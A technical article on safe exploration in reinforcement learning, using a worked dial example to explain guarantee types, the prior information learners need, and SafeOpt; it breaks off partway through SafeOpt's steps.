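# Learning an unknown safety constraint without violating it

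## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Safe exploration is the study of systems that must learn by acting when some actions are off limits and they do not know which. Usmanova, As and colleagues (2024), in *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give an industrial example. A program tunes a machine's parameters and receives only noisy measurements of how close the machine is to a temperature limit. The machine must never exceed the limit during tuning, because doing so can damage it.

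The usual way of learning from action runs straight into trouble here. Reinforcement learning learns that a cliff is dangerous by driving off it.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the learner observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. It repeats this many thousands of times, adjusting its policy (its rule for picking actions in each state) to increase its total reward. It isn't told which actions are good, so it has to try them. A standard teaching example puts the learner on a grid with a cliff along one edge, where it loses 1 point for each step and 100 for a fall. The learner finds the cliff by falling off it, and one common algorithm, Q-learning, then learns the shortest route, which runs right along the edge. It still falls occasionally because it makes one move in ten at random to keep exploring.

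Falls on a simulated grid are harmless. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026) accept in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* that a learner with an accurate simulator, or a very large set of recorded data, doesn't need safe exploration because it can practise without risking a real failure. But robots and road vehicles have complicated physics, and near-perfect simulators of them are rare, so some of the learning has to happen in the real world, where every intermediate policy must be safe, not only the final one.

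Adding a penalty for danger does not avoid this problem. The most common penalty is a pulse, which is 1 for a dangerous action and 0 for any other. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the pulse arrives only after the dangerous action, and that the learner needs many such actions before it can estimate where the danger lies. Once the learner stops acting dangerously, it also stops receiving the penalty and can forget what it learned about the danger.

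Most of the theory uses a model called the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. The learner acts in episodes of H steps. Each step yields a reward and also a cost, and the next state depends, with some randomness, on the present state and the action. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, write the task as

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ,

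where V_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π over an episode, V_c(π) is its expected total cost, and τ is a threshold that the designer fixes. At the start the learner knows τ but not the rewards, the costs or the transition probabilities. Because the threshold applies to a total, the model suits some dangers better than others. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, mention a drone, which can draw a lot of power for a moment without harm but must not run its battery flat.

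### A dial with a hidden limit

For example, a learner can set a machine's single dial once per round to any x from 0 to 10, earning x units of money. The constraint is the condition that every action must meet, which here is that the machine stays within its limit. The safety margin g(x) measures how far setting x is from that limit, and is positive on the safe side and negative beyond it.

The true constraint function is g(x) = 6 − x. The true safe set, which contains every setting that meets the real constraint, runs from 0 to 6. Any setting above 6 is a violation, even if nobody measures it. The learner is not given g or the limit of 6. It is given only that x = 0 is safe, which makes that setting its initial safe set, and that higher settings earn more. Pursuing higher earnings therefore moves it toward the unsafe settings.

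Knowing that 0 is safe settles nothing about 0.1 unless the learner can assume something about how margins vary. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on how fast the safety margin can change as the action changes:

|g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L · |x − y| for every pair of settings x and y.

The true rate on the dial is 1, but suppose the manufacturer can guarantee only an upper bound of L = 2. The learner sets the dial to 0 and measures the margin there as exactly 6. The margin at any other setting x is then at least 6 − 2x, which is not negative until x passes 3. Every setting from 0 to 3 is therefore safe under every constraint that fits both the measurement and the assumed bound. These settings make up the certified set, and another measurement at 3 would extend it.

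Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, build the same object for much more general problems. They keep every candidate constraint function that fits the feedback so far. Their "pessimistic" set contains the actions that all these candidates allow, and their "optimistic" set contains the actions that at least one allows. (They reverse the sign of the constraint, so values at or below zero are safe.) In the dial example, the optimistic set after one reading is still the whole range from 0 to 10. The learner may act only in the pessimistic set, although the best safe action may well lie outside it. Their method also needs an initial safe set, because learning with no violations is impossible without one.

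A setting of 5 is safe but not yet certified. A learner that treats it as unsafe makes a false-unsafe error and loses some money. Treating 7 as safe would be a false-safe error and would damage the machine. Regret is the total performance lost, here in money, compared with always taking the best safe action. The best safe setting is 6, so a learner that stays at 3 for 100 rounds has a regret of 300. Because regret is measured against 6 rather than 10, it excludes income that the learner could have earned only by breaking the constraint.

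### Four promises

Researchers use the words "safe" and "zero violation" for guarantees of quite different strength, and it is easy to read one as another.

The strictest requirement is that the learner must, with certainty, never violate the constraint at any step of training. Yang and colleagues aim to meet it. Their learner starts with a model that lists all the possible next states for each state and action. It takes an action only if every state on the list, however unlikely, is safe and leaves it a safe way to continue. The guarantee holds only if the true next state is always on the list. The theory covers only deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result.

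With noisy measurements, a learner usually can't be certain that an action is safe, because a series of misleading readings can fool any learner. Zero-violation learning therefore usually means that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action taken during training violates the constraint. If δ = 0.05, the chance that a training run contains any violation is at most 5%, which is different from allowing 5% of the actions to be violations. To give this guarantee for a whole run, the learner can accept only a tiny risk at each step. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that, with probability at least 1 − Tδ, all the policies its algorithm tries are safe, including exploratory ones, where T is the number of iterations. For 95% confidence over 1,000 iterations, δ in that theorem has to be 0.00005.

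The meaning of a safety guarantee also depends on what counts as a violation. Liu and colleagues guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ, that in every episode the policy's *expected* cost, averaged over everything that might happen in the episode, stays within the threshold. A policy can have an acceptable average and still break the limit in some rounds. For example, a dial policy that picks 5 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1 has a positive average margin of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6, but it violates the limit in one round out of ten on average. Kitamura and colleagues also give an episode-wise guarantee, and contrast it with instantaneous constraints, which apply at each step.

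*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven common ways to write the constraint. They differ in whether the limit applies to a single step or to a total over many steps, and in whether it must hold on average, with some probability or always. Satisfying one formulation sometimes guarantees that another is satisfied too. The probability of entering any unsafe state is never greater than the expected number of visits to unsafe states, so capping the expected number at 0.01 also caps the probability at 0.01.

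A weaker guarantee allows violations but limits their total. In several earlier algorithms that Liu and colleagues review, the bound on total violation grows like √K over K episodes. Leaving constants aside, the bound is 100 after 10,000 episodes and 1,000 after a million, so the average violation per episode shrinks towards zero while the total can keep growing. Their own algorithm for a learner that starts without a known safe policy keeps the total under a bound that does not depend on K. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) also takes bounded violation as the goal, so that violations during training stay within acceptable limits. This goal is sensible for an energy budget, but it is hard to say what limit would be acceptable for collisions, which the same paper gives as an example of what can go wrong.

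Even the sum must be defined carefully, because otherwise safe episodes can cancel out unsafe ones. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni and colleagues, 2020) drew attention to these "error cancellations". *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) describes the extreme case, in which a learner alternates between overcautious and unsafe policies and so has zero regret despite being unsafe every second episode. The paper notes that driving very carefully in the next episode does not make up for crashing the vehicle into a wall. Alternating the dial between 4 and 8 has exactly this effect. The table compares it with two other ways of using 100 rounds.

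| Settings | Rounds in violation | Total violation | Total if safe rounds offset unsafe ones | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 every time | 0 | 0 | −300 | 300 |
| 4 and 8 in turn | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 10, 9, 8, 7, then 6 for good | 4 | 10 | 10 | −10 |

The alternating learner is perfect if judged only by offset violation and regret. The last learner has negative regret because its violations earned extra money. Müller and colleagues count only the positive part of each episode's error, so a very safe episode adds zero and cannot offset an unsafe one. By that measure, the alternating learner has a violation of 100 and a regret of 100. Liu and colleagues bound a total that adds up the episodes before taking the positive part, which allows errors to cancel.

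The alternation also occurs in practice. Many practical algorithms for CMDPs put a weight on the cost, raising it when the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when the policy stays under, and the policy then oscillates around the right answer without settling on it. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) measures the effect on a quadrotor benchmark, counting violations without letting unused budget offset them. A competing method took about 10,000 episodes to settle, and more than half of its violation occurred during that time. Once settled, it still exceeded the budget about four times as often as the new method.

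The weakest promise is that there will be no violations after training has converged, which leaves out any violations during the settling phase. The "zero-constraint-violation policy" of Ma and colleagues comes with this promise. On Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, their finished policy stopped running into obstacles and hazards, while the standard constrained algorithms kept a small but positive rate of violation. They say they cannot guarantee zero violations during training, and they list the violations of the initial stage among the method's limitations. The promise suits their driving policy, which did all its training in simulation before they loaded it onto a real vehicle controller. A learner that trained on the real dial with the same promise could behave like the last row of the table, with four violations at first and none afterward.

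In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) observe that many benchmarks compare algorithms by the reward and cost of the final policy, which leaves out violations during training. Some benchmarks add the cost rate, the sum of all costs in training divided by the number of steps. Eckel and colleagues find that too coarse as well. They show two paths with similar total cost, one of which spends eight steps in a row inside the forbidden zone and the other at most three.

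A single theorem can also combine two kinds of guarantee. One theorem in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), whose subtitle includes *Zero Constraint Violation*, allows each policy in a first estimation phase to violate the constraint by a limited amount and guarantees no violation after that phase.

### What the learner can learn from

Which of these promises a designer can keep depends on what information the learner gets about the hidden limit. The most direct kind is a measured margin. After trying setting 4, the learner reads 2, perhaps with some noise. From a yes/no label, the learner finds out only that 4 was safe, and the limit could still be 4.1 or 9. A near miss is an event that came close to a violation, such as a warning light coming on when the dial is past 5 but still short of 6. A proxy cost is a measurable or learned signal used in place of the true danger,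 such as the temperature of the casing in place of the stress on a part inside. Safe demonstrations are records of a competent person at work. If an operator never went above 5, although higher settings give more reward, the records probably contain some information about the limit. A human judgement is a person's assessment of whether a setting is acceptable, ideally made before the learner uses it. A learner that can ask for help may let someone who knows the machine choose the setting. While it waits, it needs a fallback action that it knows to be safe in the present situation, which on the dial means going back to 0.

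## What a learner must be given before zero violations are possible

Whether a learner that knows one safe action can find a second depends on what it observes when it acts. The simplest feedback, a correct yes/no label on each action, is useless to a learner that must never break the constraint.

### Why a yes/no label is not enough

Suppose that after every round on the dial an inspector tells the learner, without error, whether the setting it just used was safe. The candidate constraints are all the functions that allow 0 and change at a rate of at most 2, and the learner may use only certified settings, which are safe under every candidate. The inspector's answer is therefore always "safe", which rules out no candidates, so the certified set never changes.

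One of the candidates is g(x) = −2x, which allows only 0, so the certified set contains only 0. The learner never leaves that setting, earns nothing and has a regret of 600 after 100 rounds. A larger starting set would not solve the problem, because a learner that starts with the settings from 0 to 3 would never go above 3.

Allowing a small chance of violation hardly helps. Suppose the learner must keep the chance of any violation below 5%, whichever candidate is true. On a machine where only 0 is safe, it must then stay at 0 in more than 95% of runs. Until it tries another value, it receives the same labels on every machine, so it also stays at 0 in more than 95% of runs on the real machine.

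A label on an *uncertified* setting would be informative, and the learner can get one without risk if somebody will label actions it has not tried. *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) uses such labels in an algorithm called SABRE. Between episodes, SABRE can request a noise-free label for any action in any state it has already seen. It trains safe policies solely to reach states where the remaining candidate constraints disagree about some action, so that it can request labels there. SABRE is certain never to take an unsafe action in training, but this guarantee requires a policy known to be safe everywhere (for a cleaning robot, standing still) and a list of candidates that contains the true constraint.

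If the learner can also assume that every dial setting below a safe one is safe, it could ask about 5, 7.5, 6.25 and 5.625. The four answers would place the limit between 5.625 and 6.25 before the learner touches the machine.

### What a margin reading adds

All the candidate constraints for the dial allow the setting 0, but the margin there differs between them. It is 0 under g(x) = −2x and 6 under the true constraint. The earlier reading of 6 ruled out g(x) = −2x and every other candidate that puts the limit below 3, which certified the settings from 0 to 3. SafeOpt, an algorithm for growing a safe region, repeats this step from one certified setting to the next.

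Bennett and colleagues compare yes/no labels with numerical readings for a linear safety function on a line. With exact labels, the learner can't tell whether points in the gap between the known safe points and the known unsafe ones are safe. Even noisy numerical readings reduce this undecided region to a narrow band around the limit.

Yes/no labels can also carry information about the margin if they are noisy and their probability depends on how far the action is from the limit, as Sridharan and Yoo allow. For example, a warning lamp on the machine might light with probability 1/(1 + e^g), where g is the margin. It would then light in half of all rounds at the limit, but in only about one round in 400 at setting 0, where the margin is 6. If g(x) = −2x were the true margin, the margin at setting 0 would be 0, and ten rounds there without a warning would have a probability below one in a thousand.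 Ten such rounds are therefore strong evidence against g(x) = −2x. The learner gets this evidence without leaving the safe setting, and a warning at a safe setting is not a violation.

Estimating a margin from such labels takes longest where the learner is safest, because warnings are rare there. Estimating a margin of 6 with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 1,600 rounds, compared with about 20 for a margin of 1. The learner also has to know the curve that links the margin to the probability of a warning. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024) make a similar assumption in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. They model the yes/no safety signal with a generalized linear model, in which a fixed curve turns a linear score into the label's probability, and prove that, with high probability, their learner takes only safe actions.

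### When the certified set stops growing

Even with exact margin readings, a learner can get stuck. Sridharan and Yoo give the most general account of when this happens. In each of T rounds, their learner picks an action, then sees the loss every action would have brought (a number from 0 to 1, where lower is better) and a noisy reading of the constraint at the action it took. The learner has a class F of candidate constraints that includes the true one, f\*, but does not know which one it is. An action is safe if its value under f\* is at or below zero.

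A regression method predicts the constraint value at each action the learner takes. With high probability, the total squared error of these predictions stays below a known bound. The learner keeps only the candidate constraints whose total squared difference from the predictions is within that bound, so it keeps the true constraint whenever the bound holds. In that case, the optimistic set (actions that at least one remaining candidate allows) contains every safe action, and the pessimistic set (actions that all remaining candidates allow) contains no violations.

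A standard learning method that ignores the risk then recommends an action from the optimistic set, and the algorithm replaces it with one from the pessimistic set. Sridharan and Yoo call the rule for doing this a mapping. The replacement usually loses some performance, and the loss is worth accepting only if the learner finds something out in return. They measure how much it can find out by the *width* of an action, which is the largest difference between the values that two remaining candidates give it. Their complexity measure for a round is

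V_κ = (extra loss from the replacement) − κ · (width of the replacement action),

where κ is an exchange rate between loss and information. The regret is at most the sum of V_κ over all rounds, plus the regret of the recommending method and a term for how long the class F can keep the learner uncertain. That last term depends on the *eluder dimension* of F, roughly the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each value is still uncertain after the learner has seen all the earlier ones. For linear constraints in d dimensions it grows in proportion to d, up to a logarithm.

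A small eluder dimension and good methods for prediction and recommendation do not guarantee that a learner can make progress without violating the constraint, as a simple counterexample from Sridharan and Yoo shows. Each action is a vector a, and the constraint is f · a ≤ 0 for an unknown vector f of length at most 1. The initial safe set contains only the zero vector. At least half of all directions are safe, but the learner does not know which ones. Playing zero returns only noise, whatever f is, so it rules out no candidate for f. Any other action a would be unsafe if f pointed in the same direction. The learner must therefore play zero forever, even though linear constraints are among the easiest to learn.

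The general obstacle is a safe set of actions, P\*, that the learner cannot safely expand and whose best action is worse than the best safe action by at least c\*. Even if the learner knows f\* exactly on P\*, each action outside P\* is unsafe under at least one candidate that agrees with f\* throughout P\*.

Such a learner has regret of at least T · c\*. To see why, suppose it is given all of P\* as its initial safe set, which can only help. It must play inside P\* until it can show that some action outside is safe. Until then, every reading it collects is the value of f\* at an action in P\*, plus noise. Even unlimited readings would determine f\* only on P\*, which by assumption is not enough to certify any other action. The learner therefore never leaves P\* and loses at least c\* in each of the T rounds.

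A damaged dial has such a set. Suppose only the settings from 0 to 2 and from 5 to 10 still work. The learner can measure every margin from 0 to 2 exactly and finds a margin of 4 at setting 2. With L = 2, the margin at 5 might be as low as 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, so the learner cannot go there. P\* is the range from 0 to 2, c\* is 4, and the regret over 100 rounds is at least 400. More readings would not change this, but a better guarantee from the manufacturer would. With L = 1, the margin is at least 1 at setting 5 and at least 0 at setting 6, so the learner can move from 2 directly to 5.

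Sridharan and Yoo's main negative theorem connects this obstacle to V_κ. If for some κ the long-run average of V_κ stays above zero under every possible mapping, then no algorithm that is safe in every round with high probability can have regret that grows more slowly than T. In the proof, the learner repeatedly measures the widest action in its pessimistic set. Because the eluder dimension is finite, the widths shrink towards zero, and in the limit the learner knows f\* on every action it has ever certified. The set of these actions has the properties of P\*.

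The theorem covers a narrower setting than their algorithm does. It assumes fixed losses, no outside circumstances that change from round to round, normally distributed noise, and unsafe actions with exactly the same loss as the best safe action. It also holds only in the limit, because the learner never knows f\* exactly after finitely many readings. These restrictions don't weaken the T · c\* argument once a set like P\* exists.

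### Keeping only the total small

The obstacle disappears if the learner only needs to keep its total violation small. It can then skip the mapping and directly play the recommended action from the optimistic set. Sridharan and Yoo prove that the learner's regret is at most that of the recommending method, and that the sum of its constraint values is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, when the class is simple enough.

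For any action in the optimistic set, at least one remaining candidate gives a value of zero or less. The true value can exceed that by no more than the width, so a bad violation is possible only where the candidates disagree a lot, and the reading there is informative. Their bound is on the plain sum, in which safe rounds could offset unsafe ones. But the same step of the proof also caps each violation by a width, which is never negative, so the bound also holds when only the violations are summed.

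On the undamaged dial, such a learner first tries 10 and reads a margin of −4. Since the margin changes by at most 2 per unit, nothing above 8 can be safe. It tries 8, reads −2 and rules out everything above 7. Then it tries 7, 6.5, 6.25 and so on. The violations are 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and their total never exceeds 8. The learner needed no initial safe set, and the gap in the damaged dial would not have stopped it. Whether a total of 8 is tolerable depends on whether the machine survives the first round.

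### A linear constraint with room around the start

In the linear counterexample, the learner fails because it starts exactly on the limit, with no room to move in any direction. Sridharan and Yoo get a positive result by giving the learner some room. Their constraint is f · a ≤ b with a known b > 0, and the learner knows that every available action of length at most b is safe. This implies that f has length at most 1, since a longer f would make some of these actions unsafe.

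The mapping shrinks the recommended action towards zero until every candidate allows it. Suppose the width of the recommended action is w. Some candidate gives it a value f · a of at most b, so no candidate gives it more than b + w. Multiplying the action by b/(b + w) brings all the values down to b or less. With b = 1 and w = 1, the learner can take at least half of the recommended action. With b = 0.1 and the same w, it may be able to take only one eleventh.

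Shrinking an action works because the shorter action points the same way, so measuring it still gives information about the longer one. The performance lost is at most 1/b times the information gained, up to a constant, and the regret is of order (d/b) · √T, up to logarithms. Halving the radius b doubles the bound, and as b goes to zero the bound goes to infinity, which agrees with the counterexample. The best earlier algorithm for this setting had a bound of order T^(2/3), because it explored first and exploited afterwards. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the earlier bound is 10,000 and this one is 1,000.

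The learner needs this room because its initial safe actions must give different readings under different candidate constraints, as two variants show. In the first, the constraint value passes through a fixed curve before the learner reads it, and the bound also grows as the flattest part of the curve gets flatter. A hard yes/no label is the extreme case, since its curve is flat everywhere except at the limit. In the second, there are finitely many actions, so the learner cannot shrink an action along a direction. Sridharan and Yoo instead assume that any two candidates differ by at least some Δ₀ on an action in the initial safe set, which lets the learner identify the true constraint using only known safe actions.

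Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints*, study another piece of prior knowledge, whether the best safe action has a positive margin. Their regret bound is of order T^(2/3) if the learner doesn't know this, or if the best action lies right on the limit, as it does on the dial. The bound is much better when the margin is positive and the learner knows it.

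### A safe policy, or only its cost

In constrained Markov decision processes, the learner usually starts with a *strictly safe policy*, one whose expected cost c₀ is strictly below the threshold τ. Liu and colleagues compare a learner given such a policy with one given only the fact that a policy with cost c₀ exists.

The learner that has the safe policy can, with high probability, avoid all violations. It runs that policy until its cautious estimate of the policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and the threshold τ. From then on it picks the policy with the highest optimistic estimate of reward among those whose cautiously estimated cost is within τ. Over K episodes its regret is of order √K/(τ − c₀), plus a term that does not grow with K and is proportional to 1/(τ − c₀)² when the slack τ − c₀ is below 1.

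A learner that knows only c₀ has no policy it knows to be safe for the first episode. Liu and colleagues let it aim for a threshold slightly stricter than τ and relax that threshold as its estimates improve. It uses c₀ to decide how heavily to weigh cost against reward. Its regret is of the same order in K, but it violates the constraint, and the constant bounding its total violation grows roughly as 1/(τ − c₀)².

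The learner therefore needs a safe policy, but Liu and colleagues note that it need not know the policy's cost. In the appendix to *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024) likewise drop the assumption that the cost of a known safe action is given, since the learner can estimate it by repeating that action. A learner given only a cost has no safe way to search for an action that has it.

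One safe policy is enough here, although one safe setting was not enough on the dial and these theorems assume nothing about smoothness, because the constraint applies to *expected* cost. This lets the learner mix policies. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) describes a rule in which the learner starts each episode by picking at random between the safe policy and an untested one. The probabilities are set to keep the expected cost within the threshold even if the untested policy is as bad as it could be.

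On the dial, the learner knows that the margin at 0 is 6 and that the margin at 10 is no lower than 6 − 2 × 10 = −14. If it plays 0 with probability 0.7 and 10 with probability 0.3, the average margin is at least 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 14 = 0. This policy is safe in expectation, and it gives the learner readings from the far end of the dial. But the learner damages the machine the first time it draws 10, so mixing does not overcome the obstacle of P\* when every action has to be safe.

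How much the safe policy helps depends on its margin, m. Let ρ be the largest margin of any policy. Earlier regret bounds had a leading term of at least √T/m over T episodes, which is large if the supplied policy is barely safe. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first uses the supplied policy to search for a safer one, while meeting the expected-cost constraint in every episode with high probability. It finds a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 within about 1/(mρ) episodes and uses that as its new baseline. Its regret is of order √T/ρ + 1/(mρ). With m = 0.01, ρ = 0.5 and a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, √T/m is 100,000 and the new bound is 2,200.

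They also prove that no safe algorithm can improve on this dependence by more than logarithmic factors. A learner that starts from a barely safe policy therefore can't avoid the extra regret, but incurs it only once. Pacchiano and colleagues prove a related lower bound for problems with a single decision per round. On some of these problems, any learner that respects the constraint has a regret of at least (1 − r₀)/(21(τ − c₀)²), where r₀ is the reward of the known safe action. For r₀ = 0.5 and a margin τ − c₀ of 0.01, the bound is about 238.

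### Starting without a safe action

A learner that isn't given a safe action or policy may break the constraint on its first step. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study this problem in a standard control setting. A controller must keep a system, such as a drone, near a target while random gusts push it around. The controller doesn't know exactly how the drone responds to thrust, but it must always keep the drone's expected next position within fixed limits. If the drone could respond in any way, no first action is guaranteed to be safe.

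The controller therefore needs a *feasible* range of possible responses, meaning that some single strategy is safe, with high probability, for every response in the range. Suppose a gust has pushed the drone to 4 metres from the target, where it would stay without thrust, and its expected next position must be within 1 metre of the target. If one unit of thrust moves the drone between 1 and 1.5 metres, the controller can apply 3.2 units towards the target, which leaves the drone, on average, somewhere between 0.8 metres short of the target and 0.8 metres past it. If one unit could move it anywhere from 1 to 2 metres, the controller would need at least 3 units in case the response is weak but at most 2.5 in case it is strong, so no amount of thrust is safe for the whole range.

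Schiffer and Janson assume that the controller starts with a known safe strategy that leaves a small margin, which is a slightly stronger assumption than feasibility. The controller's regret is then of order √T if the gusts are large enough compared with the distance between the limits, and of order T^(2/3) otherwise. Large gusts help because they often force the controller to correct the drone's course to stay within the limits, and these corrections reveal how the drone responds. Schiffer and Janson write that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out exactly how much prior information safe control requires.

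Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, do without the starting knowledge and accept violations. They assume only that each state has at least one safe action, which the learner has to find. Their algorithm estimates each action's cost as the lowest value consistent with the data and penalises the action only if that estimate is above zero, so early on it readily tries actions that may be unsafe. The penalty is at least k in episode k and grows with every violation, so the learner soon stops repeating actions it has found to be unsafe.

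For linear safety costs in d dimensions, with K episodes of H steps, the total violation is of order H√(dK), counted without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones. Wei and colleagues tested the algorithm for 1,000 episodes on a 10 × 10 grid with hazards. It earned about as much reward as an algorithm that ignored the hazards, and its safety cost was much lower. A standard method that lets safe steps offset unsafe ones learned little.

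They also prove that, on some problems of this kind, the expected violation of any algorithm is at least of order √(HK). *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) shows that an algorithm whose regret always grows more slowly than the number of steps T must have violations of order √(ST), where S is the number of states. A hundred times as many steps therefore means at least ten times the total violation. Liu and colleagues can still keep the total constant because their constraint applies to expected cost over an episode, and they assume that some policy meets it by some margin.

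Yes/no feedback becomes useful again if the learner can see harm when it happens and a few harmful trials are acceptable. *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes a set of machines, some of them defective. Each use of defective machine a causes visible damage with probability μ_a, and sound machines never cause damage. The learner tries the machines and discards one as soon as it causes damage.

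This rule never discards a sound machine. A defective machine with damage probability μ_a lasts 1/μ_a trials on average before it is discarded, so the expected number of trials on defective machines is at most the sum of their 1/μ_a values, however long the learner continues. With three defective machines and damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the sum is 2 + 10 + 100 = 112, and most of it comes from the machine least likely to do damage. Only three of those trials do any damage, one for each machine.

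Castellano and colleagues also bound the expected time until the learner has found every defective machine. With ten machines, the same three defective, and choices made uniformly at random, the bound is about 1,270 rounds. They extend the result to sequential problems, where damage may appear only several steps after the action that made it possible. The expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair of state and action is still finite, and the bound on it grows with that delay. This learner gets the same kind of label as the learner that was stuck at 0 on the dial, but it may try actions that it has not certified, so it sometimes receives the answer "unsafe".

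The table sets out what each kind of information buys. Regret and violation are orders of growth, without constants and logarithms.

| Information given | Violations in training | Performance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial safe set; exact yes/no labels on the learner's own actions | None | Learner never leaves its initial certified set | Argument above |
| Margin readings; a safe set that cannot expand | None | Regret at least T · c\* | Sridharan and Yoo |
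| Margin readings; linear constraint; known safe ball of radius b | None, with high probability | Regret (d/b) · √T | Sridharan and Yoo |
| Margin readings; linear constraint; only the total must be small | Total d√T | Regret of the recommending method | Sridharan and Yoo |
| Exact yes/no answers about untried actions; a known safe policy; a correct list of candidates | None, with certainty | Near-optimal safe policy, with high probability | Bennett and colleagues |
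| A strictly safe policy with margin m | None in expected cost, with high probability | Regret √T/ρ + 1/(mρ) | Zuo and Stradi |
| Only the cost of some strictly safe policy | Constant total in expected cost | Regret √K/(τ − c₀) | Liu and colleagues |
| A feasible range of responses and a safe starting controller | None in expected position, with high probability | Regret √T or T^(2/3) | Schiffer and Janson |
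| No known safe action, though one exists in every state | Total H√(dK); at least √(HK) for any algorithm on some problems | Regret √(d³H⁴K) | Wei and colleagues |
| No known safe machine; visible damage | At most the sum of 1/μ_a trials on defective machines, on average | Finds every defective machine in finite expected time | Castellano and colleagues |

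## Growing a safe region from measured margins

With exact readings, a learner on the dial can get arbitrarily close to the limit without crossing it. With L = 2, the first reading certified the settings from 0 to 3. The learner moves to 3 and reads a margin of 3, which certifies another 1.5 units, up to 4.5. There it reads a margin of 1.5, which certifies settings up to 5.25, and the next reading extends this to 5.625. Each reading halves the remaining distance to the limit at 6, so after six readings the certified set ends at about 5.91.

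The learner's pace depends on how loose the bound L is. The true rate on the dial is 1, so each reading removes a fraction 1/L of the remaining distance to the limit. With L = 1, the first reading would certify the whole true safe set. With L = 10, the learner would need 39 readings to get within 0.1 of the limit, compared with six for L = 2. A loose bound only slows the learner, but a bound below the true rate can lead to violations.

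Many algorithms of this kind choose from a finite list of actions, which also reduces what the learner earns. Suppose the dial clicks only at whole numbers. The learner goes from 0 to 3, and from there to 4, because 4.5 is not available. The margin of 2 at setting 4 certifies 5. At 5 the margin is 1, which certifies settings only up to 5.5, and the next click is at 6. The learner stops at 5 and loses 1 unit of money per round, although 6 is safe. If the dial clicked in tenths, the learner would stop at 5.9.

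### Bounds from noisy readings

Real margin readings are noisy, so the learner needs a lower bound on the margin that allows for the noise. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which gets its bounds from a statistical model called a Gaussian process.

A Gaussian process treats the unknown margins at all settings as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the margins at any two settings are correlated. The correlation is usually close to 1 for neighbouring settings and fades with distance. The model gives each setting a mean μ, the best guess of the margin there, and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty. A reading moves the means at nearby settings towards the measured value and reduces the uncertainty there, but has little effect far away.

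For a single reading y at setting 0, the formulas are short. Let the prior mean be 0 everywhere, κ the prior standard deviation, s the standard deviation of the noise, and ρ(x) the correlation between the margins at 0 and x. Then

μ(x) = ρ(x) · y · κ²/(κ² + s²)

σ(x)² = κ² · (1 − ρ(x)² · κ²/(κ² + s²)).

The table uses κ = 5, s = 0.5 and ρ(x) = exp(−x²/50), and assumes that the learner reads 6 at setting 0.

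| Setting | Mean μ | Standard deviation σ | Lower bound μ − 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 4.9 |
| 1 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.8 | −0.6 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 4.4 | −5.9 |

If these lower bounds are right, settings 1 and 2 are safe. The best guess for setting 3's margin is a comfortable 5, but the learner is not allowed to try that setting yet because the margin could still plausibly be negative.

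The table subtracts 2σ. In general the interval is μ ± βσ, and the safety of the whole method depends on β. For a single setting and a single round, β = 2 would cover the truth about 95% of the time if the model were right. SafeOpt needs much more, because the true function must lie inside the interval at every setting and in every round. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) give the most common choice in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*:

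β = B + R · √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

Here B is an upper bound on the function's norm, a measure of its size and roughness relative to the kernel. R describes the noise, and γ is the most information the readings so far could have given about the function. With this β, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ, if B really is an upper bound. This β is often too large to be practical. According to Fiedler and colleagues, every implementation they know of replaced it with a rule of thumb, often a constant such as 2, 3 or 4, and the guarantee does not cover these replacements.

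### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt starts from an initial safe set and repeats five steps. Write l(x) and u(x) for the lower and upper bounds at setting x.

1. Compute μ ± βσ for every setting and keep only the part that overlaps with the interval from the previous round, so that the bounds never loosen.
2. Certify every setting x′ for which some already certified x satisfies l(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ 0.
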